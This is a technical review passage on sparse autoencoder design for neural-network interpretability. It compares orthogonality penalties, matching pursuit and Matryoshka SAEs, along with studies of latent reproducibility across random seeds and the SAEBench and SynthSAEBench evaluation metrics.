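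The factor $\rho_i^2$ can be very small in practice. If two latents had a cosine of 0.12, like that between the "short" latent and the "starts with S" direction, the penalty would have a weight of only 0.014. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor, however, the penalty also acted on unrelated latents and the reconstruction became much worse.

#### Decorrelation without a decoder

One can also train an encoder with no decoder at all. There is then no reconstruction error to stop every latent from learning the same thing, so a decorrelation term has to do that. A simple version adds up the squared correlations between the activations of different latents:

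$$L_{\text{corr}}=\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{corr}(z_i,z_j)^2$$

The decorrelation penalty encourages statistical independence, whereas OrtSAE encourages geometric independence. Two latents that always fire together at proportional strengths add 1 to the penalty. Two on-or-off latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, but never on the same ones, have a correlation of about −0.01 and add 0.0001. The penalty therefore strongly discourages duplicates that fire together but hardly affects sharding. It also penalises a pair of latents that correctly detect French text and accented letters, because those features are correlated. The comparisons by Korznikov, Jin, Cao and their colleagues do not include such an objective, so they give no evidence of how it would affect absorption.

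### Selecting latents one after another

The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder. It selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the input, and chooses the next from what remains. TopK instead computes all the pre-activations from the original input and selects the k largest at once.

Take two latents with directions $v_1=(1,\,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the input $4v_1+3v_2=(5.8,\,2.4)$:

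1. The dot products with the input are 5.8 and 5.4, so the encoder selects latent 1 with an activation of 5.8.
2. Subtracting $5.8v_1$ leaves a residual of $(0,\,2.4)$.
3. The dot product of latent 2 with this residual is 1.92, so latent 2 receives that activation.
4. The new residual is $(-1.15,\,0.86)$, with a squared length of 2.07, or 5% of the input's.

Latent 2 can lower the loss only by explaining what latent 1 did not. An exact duplicate of latent 1 would have a dot product of zero with the residual in step 2, so the encoder would not select it. The paper calls this property conditional orthogonality. Directions in the dictionary may overlap, but each new latent explains something at right angles to the contribution just removed.

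The activations still differ from the true strengths of 4 and 3. An older algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, recalculates all the activations after each selection and would recover both strengths exactly. The SAE skips this step, so its residual is guaranteed to be at right angles only to the latest feature selected. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the residual is often nearly at right angles to the earlier ones too.

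Matching pursuit reconstructs activations efficiently but doesn't seem to prevent absorption. When Cao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction of all the designs but did worse than plain TopK on absorption, splitting and composition, and its latents were harder to interpret. The comparison is imperfect because they capped the number of active latents for matching pursuit and reported the resulting average, whereas the other SAEs had a set L0.

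The greedy choice may explain the absorption. Suppose again that an input contains "dog" and "labrador" at strength 1, and that the dictionary has a latent along "dog" and an absorbing latent along the sum of the two. The absorbing latent has a dot product of 1.41 with the input, compared with 1 for the "dog" latent, so the encoder selects it first. It accounts for the whole input, so the "dog" latent does not activate.

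### A matched comparison

Most of these results can't be ranked against one another because the experimental setups differ. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the language model around an SAE with 20 active latents, and Cao and colleagues used a smaller model and a narrower dictionary. Jin and colleagues give the widest matched comparison, in which all the SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and the same 500 million tokens. The first three rows below are averages over five training runs, with 95% intervals for absorption.

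| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output preserved | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Mean cosine with nearest neighbour | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Absorption | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Dead latents | 0.06% | 0.10% | 4.61% | 0.90% |

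"Output preserved" measures how closely the model's predictions match the originals when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. A perfect match scores 1, and setting the activations to zero scores 0. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating a few latents can remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether ablating the latents for one class affects only that class.

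Matryoshka has the least absorption and the best scores on both interventions, though it slightly degrades the model's output. Jin and colleagues write in one passage that C²R consistently has the best absorption, but Matryoshka's is better in their own averages. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so the difference in absorption between them is uncertain.

The argument for C²R is that it preserves reconstruction. Jin and colleagues call it the best choice among methods that do so, which is fair at its default strength. A stronger penalty is less attractive. In a single run, doubling the penalty weight lowered absorption to 0.043 but also reduced the output score to 0.952, and Matryoshka did better on both measures.

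Korznikov and colleagues found the same trade-off in a matched comparison on layer 20 of the same model, at an L0 of 70. Matryoshka cut absorption from BatchTopK's 0.220 to 0.015, but explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.811. OrtSAE cut absorption less, to 0.095, and explained variance fell only to 0.836. The gap in explained variance was wider on Llama-3-8B, at 0.762 for OrtSAE and 0.722 for Matryoshka.

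Some of OrtSAE's latents die, a drawback that its headline results do not include. OrtSAE penalises rare and frequent latents equally, and Jin and colleagues argue that this can drive a rare latent away from a useful direction before it has stabilised. C²R scales the penalty by activation, which may be why fewer of its latents died. Dead latents could also make up part of the 9% of OrtSAE latents that had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE.

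### Does a lower cosine mean better latents?

A penalty on cosines will lower cosines, so that result says little about whether the latents have improved. Several other metrics are nearly as circular. Korznikov and colleagues measure composition by how well a meta-SAE can rebuild the decoder columns from about four parts each. Columns that are almost perpendicular are hard to rebuild from a few shared parts, whatever they mean, so the penalty lowers this score almost automatically. The same applies to their clustering measure, which counts links between columns with high cosines. (Jin and colleagues also report "composition", but they mean the nearest-neighbour cosine itself, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.)

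Absorption is better evidence than cosine similarity because it depends on which latents fire. OrtSAE and C²R both reduce absorption by more than half, and their intervals are well separated from BatchTopK's. Both also improve spurious correlation removal. But OrtSAE barely changes targeted probe perturbation in the matched comparison, and Korznikov and colleagues found no clear gain in sparse probing, in interpretability scores, or on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing others. The penalty therefore helps, but much less than the drop in cosine similarity suggests.

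Selecting SAEs for low cosines can rule out ones with lower absorption. Matryoshka's nearest-neighbour cosine is nearly twice OrtSAE's, but its absorption is less than half of OrtSAE's. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, the lowest in that experiment, while the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.57, well above BatchTopK's.

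### When the overlap is real

A penalty on overlap could also erase a true pattern if related features have related directions in the network. OrtSAE's directions have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.104, while 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would average just under 0.1. So on average, OrtSAE's directions retain hardly any sign of which latents are close in meaning, though some close pairs may survive.

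Discouraging overlap is harmless if the overlap came from a shared general feature. An SAE can represent a labrador with one latent for "dog" and a perpendicular one for what distinguishes labradors. Korznikov and colleagues take this view, attributing overlap mainly to absorption and composition, and their "Queen" example fits it. Discouraging overlap is harmful if two features overlap without sharing a nameable part, because perpendicular latents would then misdescribe them. A nearly unchanged explained variance can't distinguish these cases, since the reconstruction may be equally good in both.

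The hierarchical designs depend on some overlap. Tree SAE requires the directions of both parent and child to align with the child's concept, and Cao and colleagues prove that their gate and loss together favour this alignment for the parent. An orthogonality penalty would work against it. *MetaSAEs* similarly criticises OrtSAE for treating all pairs alike, and proposes penalising decomposable columns as a more selective alternative. Jin and colleagues concede that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned, and say that the question needs further study. They point out that over 99% of its latents remain in use, but a latent can remain in use after the penalty has moved it.

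Feature manifolds are the clearest case of real overlap. A cosine limit of 0.1 would leave room for only four evenly spaced latents around a circle. Whether the limit helps depends on whether the user wants separate latents for different pieces of the manifold. The problem may be uncommon in language models. Michaud and colleagues found cosines well above chance in language-model SAEs, but no large share of latents with an extremely close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined, those neighbours were all dead. SAEs on the vision model Inception-v1 had a meaningful share of very close latents, so a strong orthogonality penalty seems riskier there. Subspace-aware SAEs avoid the conflict between orthogonality and manifolds by giving a manifold a group of latents.

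The table matches each problem with the objective that acts on it most directly.

| Problem | Suitable objective | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Near-parallel decoder directions | OrtSAE | More dead latents, and possible loss of real overlap |
| One feature divided among aligned latents by context | C²R | A weight to tune, and worse reconstruction if it is too high |
| General latents that fall silent | Matryoshka | About 50% more training time, lower explained variance, and hedging in small prefixes |
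| No record of which latents belong together | Tree SAE | Many dead latents |
| Latents that combine several parts | *MetaSAEs* | A second SAE to train |
| Interventions that disturb other latents | All-pairs penalty, with the model fine-tuned around the SAE | A changed language model, and inconsistent gains at weaker settings |
| Duplicates that fire together | Decorrelation of activations | Pressure against real correlations, and little effect on sharding |
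| Poor reconstruction from few latents | Matching pursuit | Step-by-step encoding, and more absorption than TopK |

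## Testing whether the same latents return with a new random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Training the same design again with a different seed shows how much of the dictionary depends on those starting weights. A latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the network, even if it is well separated from its neighbours.

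### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Shuffling them, with each encoder row and decoder column moved together, leaves the SAE's outputs unchanged. A comparison therefore has to pair latents by similarity:

1. Train two or more SAEs on the same activations, changing only the seed.
2. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
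3. Pair the latents. Best-match pairing gives each latent its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has the same one. One-to-one pairing uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairs with the highest total cosine without using any latent twice.
4. Call a latent shared if the cosine with its partner reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, and report the shared fraction.

Suppose that SAE A has two near-duplicates, A1 and A2, while SAE B has only one latent in that direction.

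| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Best-match pairing matches both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so the shared fraction is 100%. One-to-one pairing can use B1 only once. The pairing with the highest total cosine, $0.98+0.35+0.90=2.23$, matches A2 with B2. The shared fraction drops to 67%, and the mean cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.74.

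Best-match pairing would also give 67% if it started from B, because B2 has no close counterpart in A. The duplicate inflates the score only when the comparison starts from the redundant dictionary. One-to-one pairing can also miss redundancy, because if both SAEs had the same duplicates, they would all count as shared.

In practice, the two rules have given nearly the same results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same shared fraction with either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched by either rule were matched by both. It must therefore be rare in those SAEs for one run to duplicate a direction that another run doesn't.

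### What two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose run the one-to-one pairing on the decoder directions and again on the encoder vectors. They use a strict criterion, counting a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

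In a comparison of nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, that share would be $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%. So latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are, and a few more seeds won't reproduce all the unmatched ones.

The overlap in latents between seeds fell as the SAE got wider or $k$ got larger, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

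Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to TopK in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They average the absolute cosine similarity over one-to-one pairs of latents, without a threshold, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. On synthetic data generated from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, TopK's directions matched the true ones with a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE.

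This test favoured TopK because the researchers set $k$ to the true number of active features. The ReLU result may also be little better than chance. In eight dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, although one-to-one pairing would lower that somewhat. The test is therefore weak evidence against the ranking that Paulo and Belrose found on a real network.

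Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct a suitable set of inputs exactly with $k$ active latents per input. For $n$ latents, the set contains $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ inputs. This comes to 940,800 for the toy problem, where they used 50,000, and more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 latents with $k=64$. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct their inputs exactly, so the theorem can't guarantee that two of them will learn the same latents.

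### How often each latent comes back

Two runs are too few to measure how often a latent returns, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The mean rate was about 75%. They call latents stable if the rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

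They also compared sparsity rules on the same layer:

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

This matches Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 training is more reproducible. At similar L0, the L1 SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately, but this difference doesn't fully explain its stability. The second L1 SAE has more stable latents than the first TopK SAE at nearly the same explained variance, though it uses almost three times as many latents per input.

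Longer training reduced the unstable share of latents in the main TopK design, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Individual unstable latents had little effect on the network. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To more than offset this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues silenced four unstable latents for every stable one. Silencing the stable latents still did much more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatic explanations of unstable latents often described spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

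#### Reproducible subspaces

Two runs can learn the same subspace but different directions within it, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by calculating the effective rank of the decoder directions, which was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did.

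This is good evidence that unstable latents aren't random noise. But the subspace still has about 450 to 500 dimensions (59–65% of 768), so knowing it doesn't help much in predicting the direction of any one latent.

A toy experiment supports the idea only in part. The artificial data had 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this low rate. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6°, so each direction in the plane matches a quarter of the others. If a second run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, at least one would match a given direction there 99.7% of the time. Either the learned latents also had components outside the plane, or very few of them lay in it.

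#### A dictionary from pooled latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a more stable SAE:

1. Pool the latents from several runs, and drop any whose direction has a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool.
2. Keep the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often.
3. Train the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE's explained variance nearly matched that of an ordinary one. It scored higher on automatic explanations (0.850, up from 0.818) and sparse probing (0.673, up from 0.656). It scored lower on spurious correlation removal (0.258, down from 0.269) and targeted probe perturbation (0.090, down from 0.107), so the gain in stability did not improve interventions.

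The first step also means that the new SAE starts without near-duplicates, but the method requires several full training runs. The final tuning lowered the reappearance rates of some latents, which suggests that less reproducible directions help reconstruction.

### Large $k$ and crowded directions

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$ and a billion tokens per run. They counted a latent as stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

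| $k$ | Live | Stable, as a share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At $k=256$, 69.3% of the latents never fired. Lim and colleagues argue that these dead latents don't explain the collapse, since only about 16% of the live ones were stable. They also replaced the 0.7 threshold with one based on the similarity between unrelated latents. This raised the matched share at $k=256$ to at most 15%, compared with at least 65.7% at the smaller values of $k$.

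These tests rule out a simple counting error, but they don't show that a large $k$ is enough to cause instability. Leaving dead latents out of the count can't undo their effect on training. Only about 2,500 latents ever fire, and 256 are active on each token, so each of them fires on about 10% of tokens on average, compared with 0.8% at $k=64$. Also, 256 is half the number of activation dimensions, so many different sets of latents could reconstruct an input well. A run at $k=256$ with few dead latents would help separate these causes.

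#### Crowding without duplicates

The best single predictor of a latent's stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region could rotate between runs.

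Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. At $k=64$, crowding scored 0.816 and firing frequency 0.610. A combination of six statistics scored 0.869. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M also worked on two larger Pythia models, but it did worse than chance on GPT-2 until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

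Crowding could predict matches merely because a dense region contains more directions to match. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the other dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two dictionaries. After the rotation, crowding predicted the best matches no better than chance.

Matched latents also tended to fire on the same tokens. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Crowded latents therefore seem to return as the same latents, rather than just matching an arbitrary neighbour that passes the threshold.

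This evidence doesn't refute the shared-subspace explanation of instability, because the activation test covers latents that had a match, while Gerasimov and colleagues were explaining those that didn't.

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that attract latents in every run, while isolated latents may be artefacts of the starting weights. The second idea seems plausible, because random directions are isolated and a latent that learns little stays near its random start. The researchers could test it by measuring how far each latent moves during training.

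*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) includes a theorem about finding the active latents on an input when the dictionary is already known. The paper links low similarity between dictionary directions to stable features, which appears to conflict with the finding above, but the theorem doesn't cover whether two training runs will learn the same dictionary.

Crowding is also different from redundancy. Lim and colleagues found that almost none of their live latents were near-duplicates, whereas Zhang and Wang found redundancy concentrated in the dominant latents. Both results can be right, because a low rate of duplicates across a whole dictionary doesn't rule out redundancy among the latents that contribute most. If the ten most dominant latents in a dictionary of 8,192 were all redundant, they would make up only 0.12% of it.

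### Penalising the weights

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook tried to make SAEs more reproducible by adding an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights, to the loss. They began with MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent.

| Starting weights and decoder | Penalty | Decoder match above 0.7 | Strictly shared |
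|---|---|---|---|
| Untied start | None | 3.6% | 0% |
| Tied start, unit-norm columns | None | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied start | L2 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied start, unit-norm columns | L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

In a tied start, each encoder vector begins training as a copy of its decoder direction. Jedryszek and Crook tested tied starts and unit-norm columns only together, so we can't tell from the table which one matters. The combination greatly increased decoder matches but hardly changed strict sharing without the L2 penalty.

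The encoder must have caused that gap, probably because pixels near the image border are almost always black. An input that is always zero sends no gradient to the encoder weights attached to it, so those weights keep their random starting values, which differ between seeds. The decoder does receive a gradient there, because it has to reproduce the black pixels. An L2 penalty would remove this difference by shrinking the unused encoder weights, though the study didn't test that mechanism.

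On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised strict sharing among live latents from under 2% to about 35%. It also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k=40$. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

Steering results need the same caution, because Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 latents from each SAE but counted only those for which a language model produced a valid explanation. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but 115 of the penalised SAE's latents had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%.

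The penalty may help simply by reducing the dictionary to a better size. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents from the start would learn similar latents, but they didn't train one. Paulo and Belrose's finding that narrower SAEs share more latents across seeds supports this. At $k=40$, the average absolute cosine among live latents was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it, so less overlap between directions doesn't explain the improvement.

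### Anchoring directions to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can go. They group the activations of a vision model into 32,000 clusters and collect the cluster centres in a matrix $C$. The decoder directions are then the rows of

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it forms a weighted average of cluster centres. $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from that average. Without $\Lambda$, no decoder direction can point away from the data.

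On DINOv2, this raised the mean cosine between one-to-one pairs from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927, with almost no loss of explained variance (89.3% instead of 89.5%). The method also identified known objects in artificial collages more accurately (94% compared with 81%). The collage result is useful evidence because a perfectly reproducible dictionary could still miss the objects.

Part of the gain in stability may come from how the decoder is initialised. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each decoder direction starts at a particular cluster centre. If every run uses the same centres in the same order, the seed no longer changes these initial directions, which removes one of the sources of variation the test is meant to measure. This is a legitimate way to get a reproducible dictionary, but it doesn't show that the data determine the dictionary uniquely.

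Coherence, a measure of how similar the directions within one dictionary are, also rose from 0.728 to 0.973, so the method may be worse for a user who wants distinct latents. It may not suit language models either, because Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction when they tried it on text.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The studies count different things, even when they all describe the result as stability or consistency.

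| Study | Pairing | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Latents shared with one other run | 42% and 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Best match, decoder | Mean chance of a match in another run | 0.75 |
| Lim and colleagues | Best match, decoder | Latents matched in both of two other runs | 64%, 56% and 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Shared latents among live ones | Under 2%, then about 35% |
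| Song and colleagues | One-to-one, decoder | Mean absolute cosine | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues | One-to-one, decoder | Mean cosine | 0.542, then 0.927 |

The number of runs alone can change whether a latent counts as stable. A latent with a 75% chance of reappearing in each run has a 56% chance of matching in both of two other runs and a 32% chance of matching in all of four. With 95 other runs, it would almost never reach the 95% that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a stable latent.

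A mean cosine can't be converted into the fraction of latents that two runs share. Fel and colleagues say that a mean near 0.5 implies, as a first approximation, that half the concepts remain and the rest are new. But the mean would also be 0.5 if every pair had a cosine of 0.5, and then no pair would pass a threshold of 0.7. Measures that use absolute cosines differ in another way, because they count two opposite directions as a match.

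Requiring the encoders to match can matter even more. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the figures were 83.5% and 28.9%. (This study varied the amount of data, not the seed. Two of its three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights.)

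Studies that define a match in the same way can still differ in training. Lim et al. and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Lim et al. found that 64% of latents had decoder matches in both other runs at $k=64$, while Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% had a decoder match above 0.7 without the L2 penalty. Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs were twice as wide, and the amount of training may have differed too. Readers therefore can't infer much about an architecture from a match percentage without knowing how the SAEs were trained.

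Most of these tests also keep the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes their runs easier to match, so stability may be lower when the data order also changes.

### Failure, or several good bases

An unstable latent may still describe something real. If a feature occupies a plane or a curve, several dictionaries can describe it equally well. A claim about the whole subspace might then hold across seeds, but a claim that one latent is a basic unit of the network would not. The network may also have more real features than the dictionary has latents, so that each run finds a different selection.

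Paulo and Belrose found some evidence for the second possibility. One latent without a counterpart fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. But a good explanation doesn't show that the trained network uses the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and also got high explanation scores, although few of those latents were stable.

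Stable latents aren't necessarily correct either. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two SAEs on data with known features. Latents that were more alike across the SAEs tended to be closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.625, but this similarity leaves about 60% of the variation in closeness unexplained. The training objective can also lead every run to the same wrong answer. When $k$ is too small, for instance, tilted latents can give the lowest loss, and a new seed would then reproduce the error.

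A user could distinguish a change of basis from a failure by examining the second SAE on the inputs where the unmatched latents fire. If a few of its latents reconstruct the same contribution on those inputs, and removing either group changes the network's output in the same way, the two runs have probably divided one subspace differently. If the contribution remains in the second SAE's reconstruction error, that SAE has missed something the first one captured. If removing the unmatched latents barely changes the output on a broad sample of text, their absence from the second SAE matters little in practice.

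## Comparing designs with metrics, controls and known answers

A design can consistently produce the same wrong latents. Checking whether a change has improved an SAE requires metrics that respond to the fault it is meant to fix, a control that shows how random latents would score, and ideally a test with known features.

### What the usual measures can detect

Replacing a latent with two exact copies can leave reconstruction and the number of dead latents unchanged while barely affecting L0. Searching the decoder would reveal the copies, but not when they fire or what they do to the network.

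| Measure | Part of the SAE it depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Encoder and decoder together | Duplicates, absorption, merged features |
| L0 and dead latents | Encoder | Duplicates, and whether the right latents fire |
| Decoder cosine | Decoder | When latents fire, and their effects |
| Probing and automated explanations | Encoder | Wrong decoder directions |
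| Interventions | Encoder and decoder | Any concept without labelled examples |

Probing with a single latent loses accuracy if an SAE splits a concept among latents that fire in separate contexts, but not if two copies of a latent always fire together. Ablating a fixed number of latents becomes less effective in both cases, because one concept then takes up several of them.

### The tasks in SAEBench

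Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures into a standard suite:

- **Loss recovered** compares the language model's prediction loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place ($H^*$), with the original activations ($H_{\text{orig}}$) and with the activations set to zero ($H_0$). The score is $(H^*-H_0)/(H_{\text{orig}}-H_0)$. Losses of 2.7, 2.5 and 12 would give 0.98.
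- **Automated interpretability** asks one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description which passages activate it.
- **Sparse probing** picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on those latents alone.
- **Absorption** extends the first-letter test to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.
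- **RAVEL** copies selected latent values from one entity to another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning** pushes latents associated with biology to negative values and checks whether the model loses hazardous biological knowledge but keeps its other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier for profession on data in which gender gives the answer away, then ablates the latents most associated with gender. If the biased classifier scores 60% on balanced data, an unbiased one 90%, and the biased one 75% after the ablation, the ablation has closed half the gap and SCR is 0.5.
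- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the latents that matter most to the classifier for one class. If that classifier loses 15 points of accuracy and the classifiers for other classes lose 2 on average, TPP is 0.13.

SCR and TPP set latents to zero rather than steering with them because zeroing removes a concept completely only if one has found all of its latents. Steering can work through a few strong latents even when a concept is spread over many.

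Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated explanations, but in most designs it worsened absorption and SCR. Selecting SAEs by reconstruction would therefore tend to favour ones with more absorption.

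Many of the scores also change with L0, so a design can seem better only because it fires more latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200. They also advise against combining the measures into a single score, since the weights would be arbitrary. Their results may not carry over to small models. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

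### Data with known features

Apart from loss recovered and automated interpretability, these tasks need labelled concepts, which cover a tiny part of what a language model represents. *SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The thresholds set how common each feature is, from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
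2. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature, averaging between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, add up the results, and add a constant offset.

The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, where each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. The features are also in superposition, with an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour. The added correlation, which comes from 25 shared random factors, is weak. The settings imply that the underlying numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Most of the strong dependence therefore comes from the hierarchy.

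The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because a real SAE presumably also has fewer latents than the network has features.

Two scores compare the decoder with the true directions $d_i$. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), despite its name, is the mean absolute cosine over one-to-one pairs of latents and features, matched by the same method used for latents from two seeds. Uniqueness pairs each latent with its closest feature, even if another latent has the same one, and divides the number of distinct features in these pairs by the number of latents.

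Suppose there are four perpendicular features and four latents, and latents 1 and 2 both track feature 1. The table gives their cosines.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Latent 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each latent chose freely, the average cosine would be 0.98, and the dictionary would look almost perfect. MCC can use feature 1 only once, so it pairs latent 2 with feature 4:

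$$\text{MCC}=\frac{0.98+0.31+1+1}{4}=0.82$$

The latents choose features 1, 1, 2 and 3, so uniqueness is $3/4=0.75$.

Uniqueness is misleading by itself because it ignores how close each match is. If 4,096 random latents were each matched to one of 16,384 features, the matches would include about 3,620 different features, for a uniqueness of 0.88, but the MCC would be only about 0.15.

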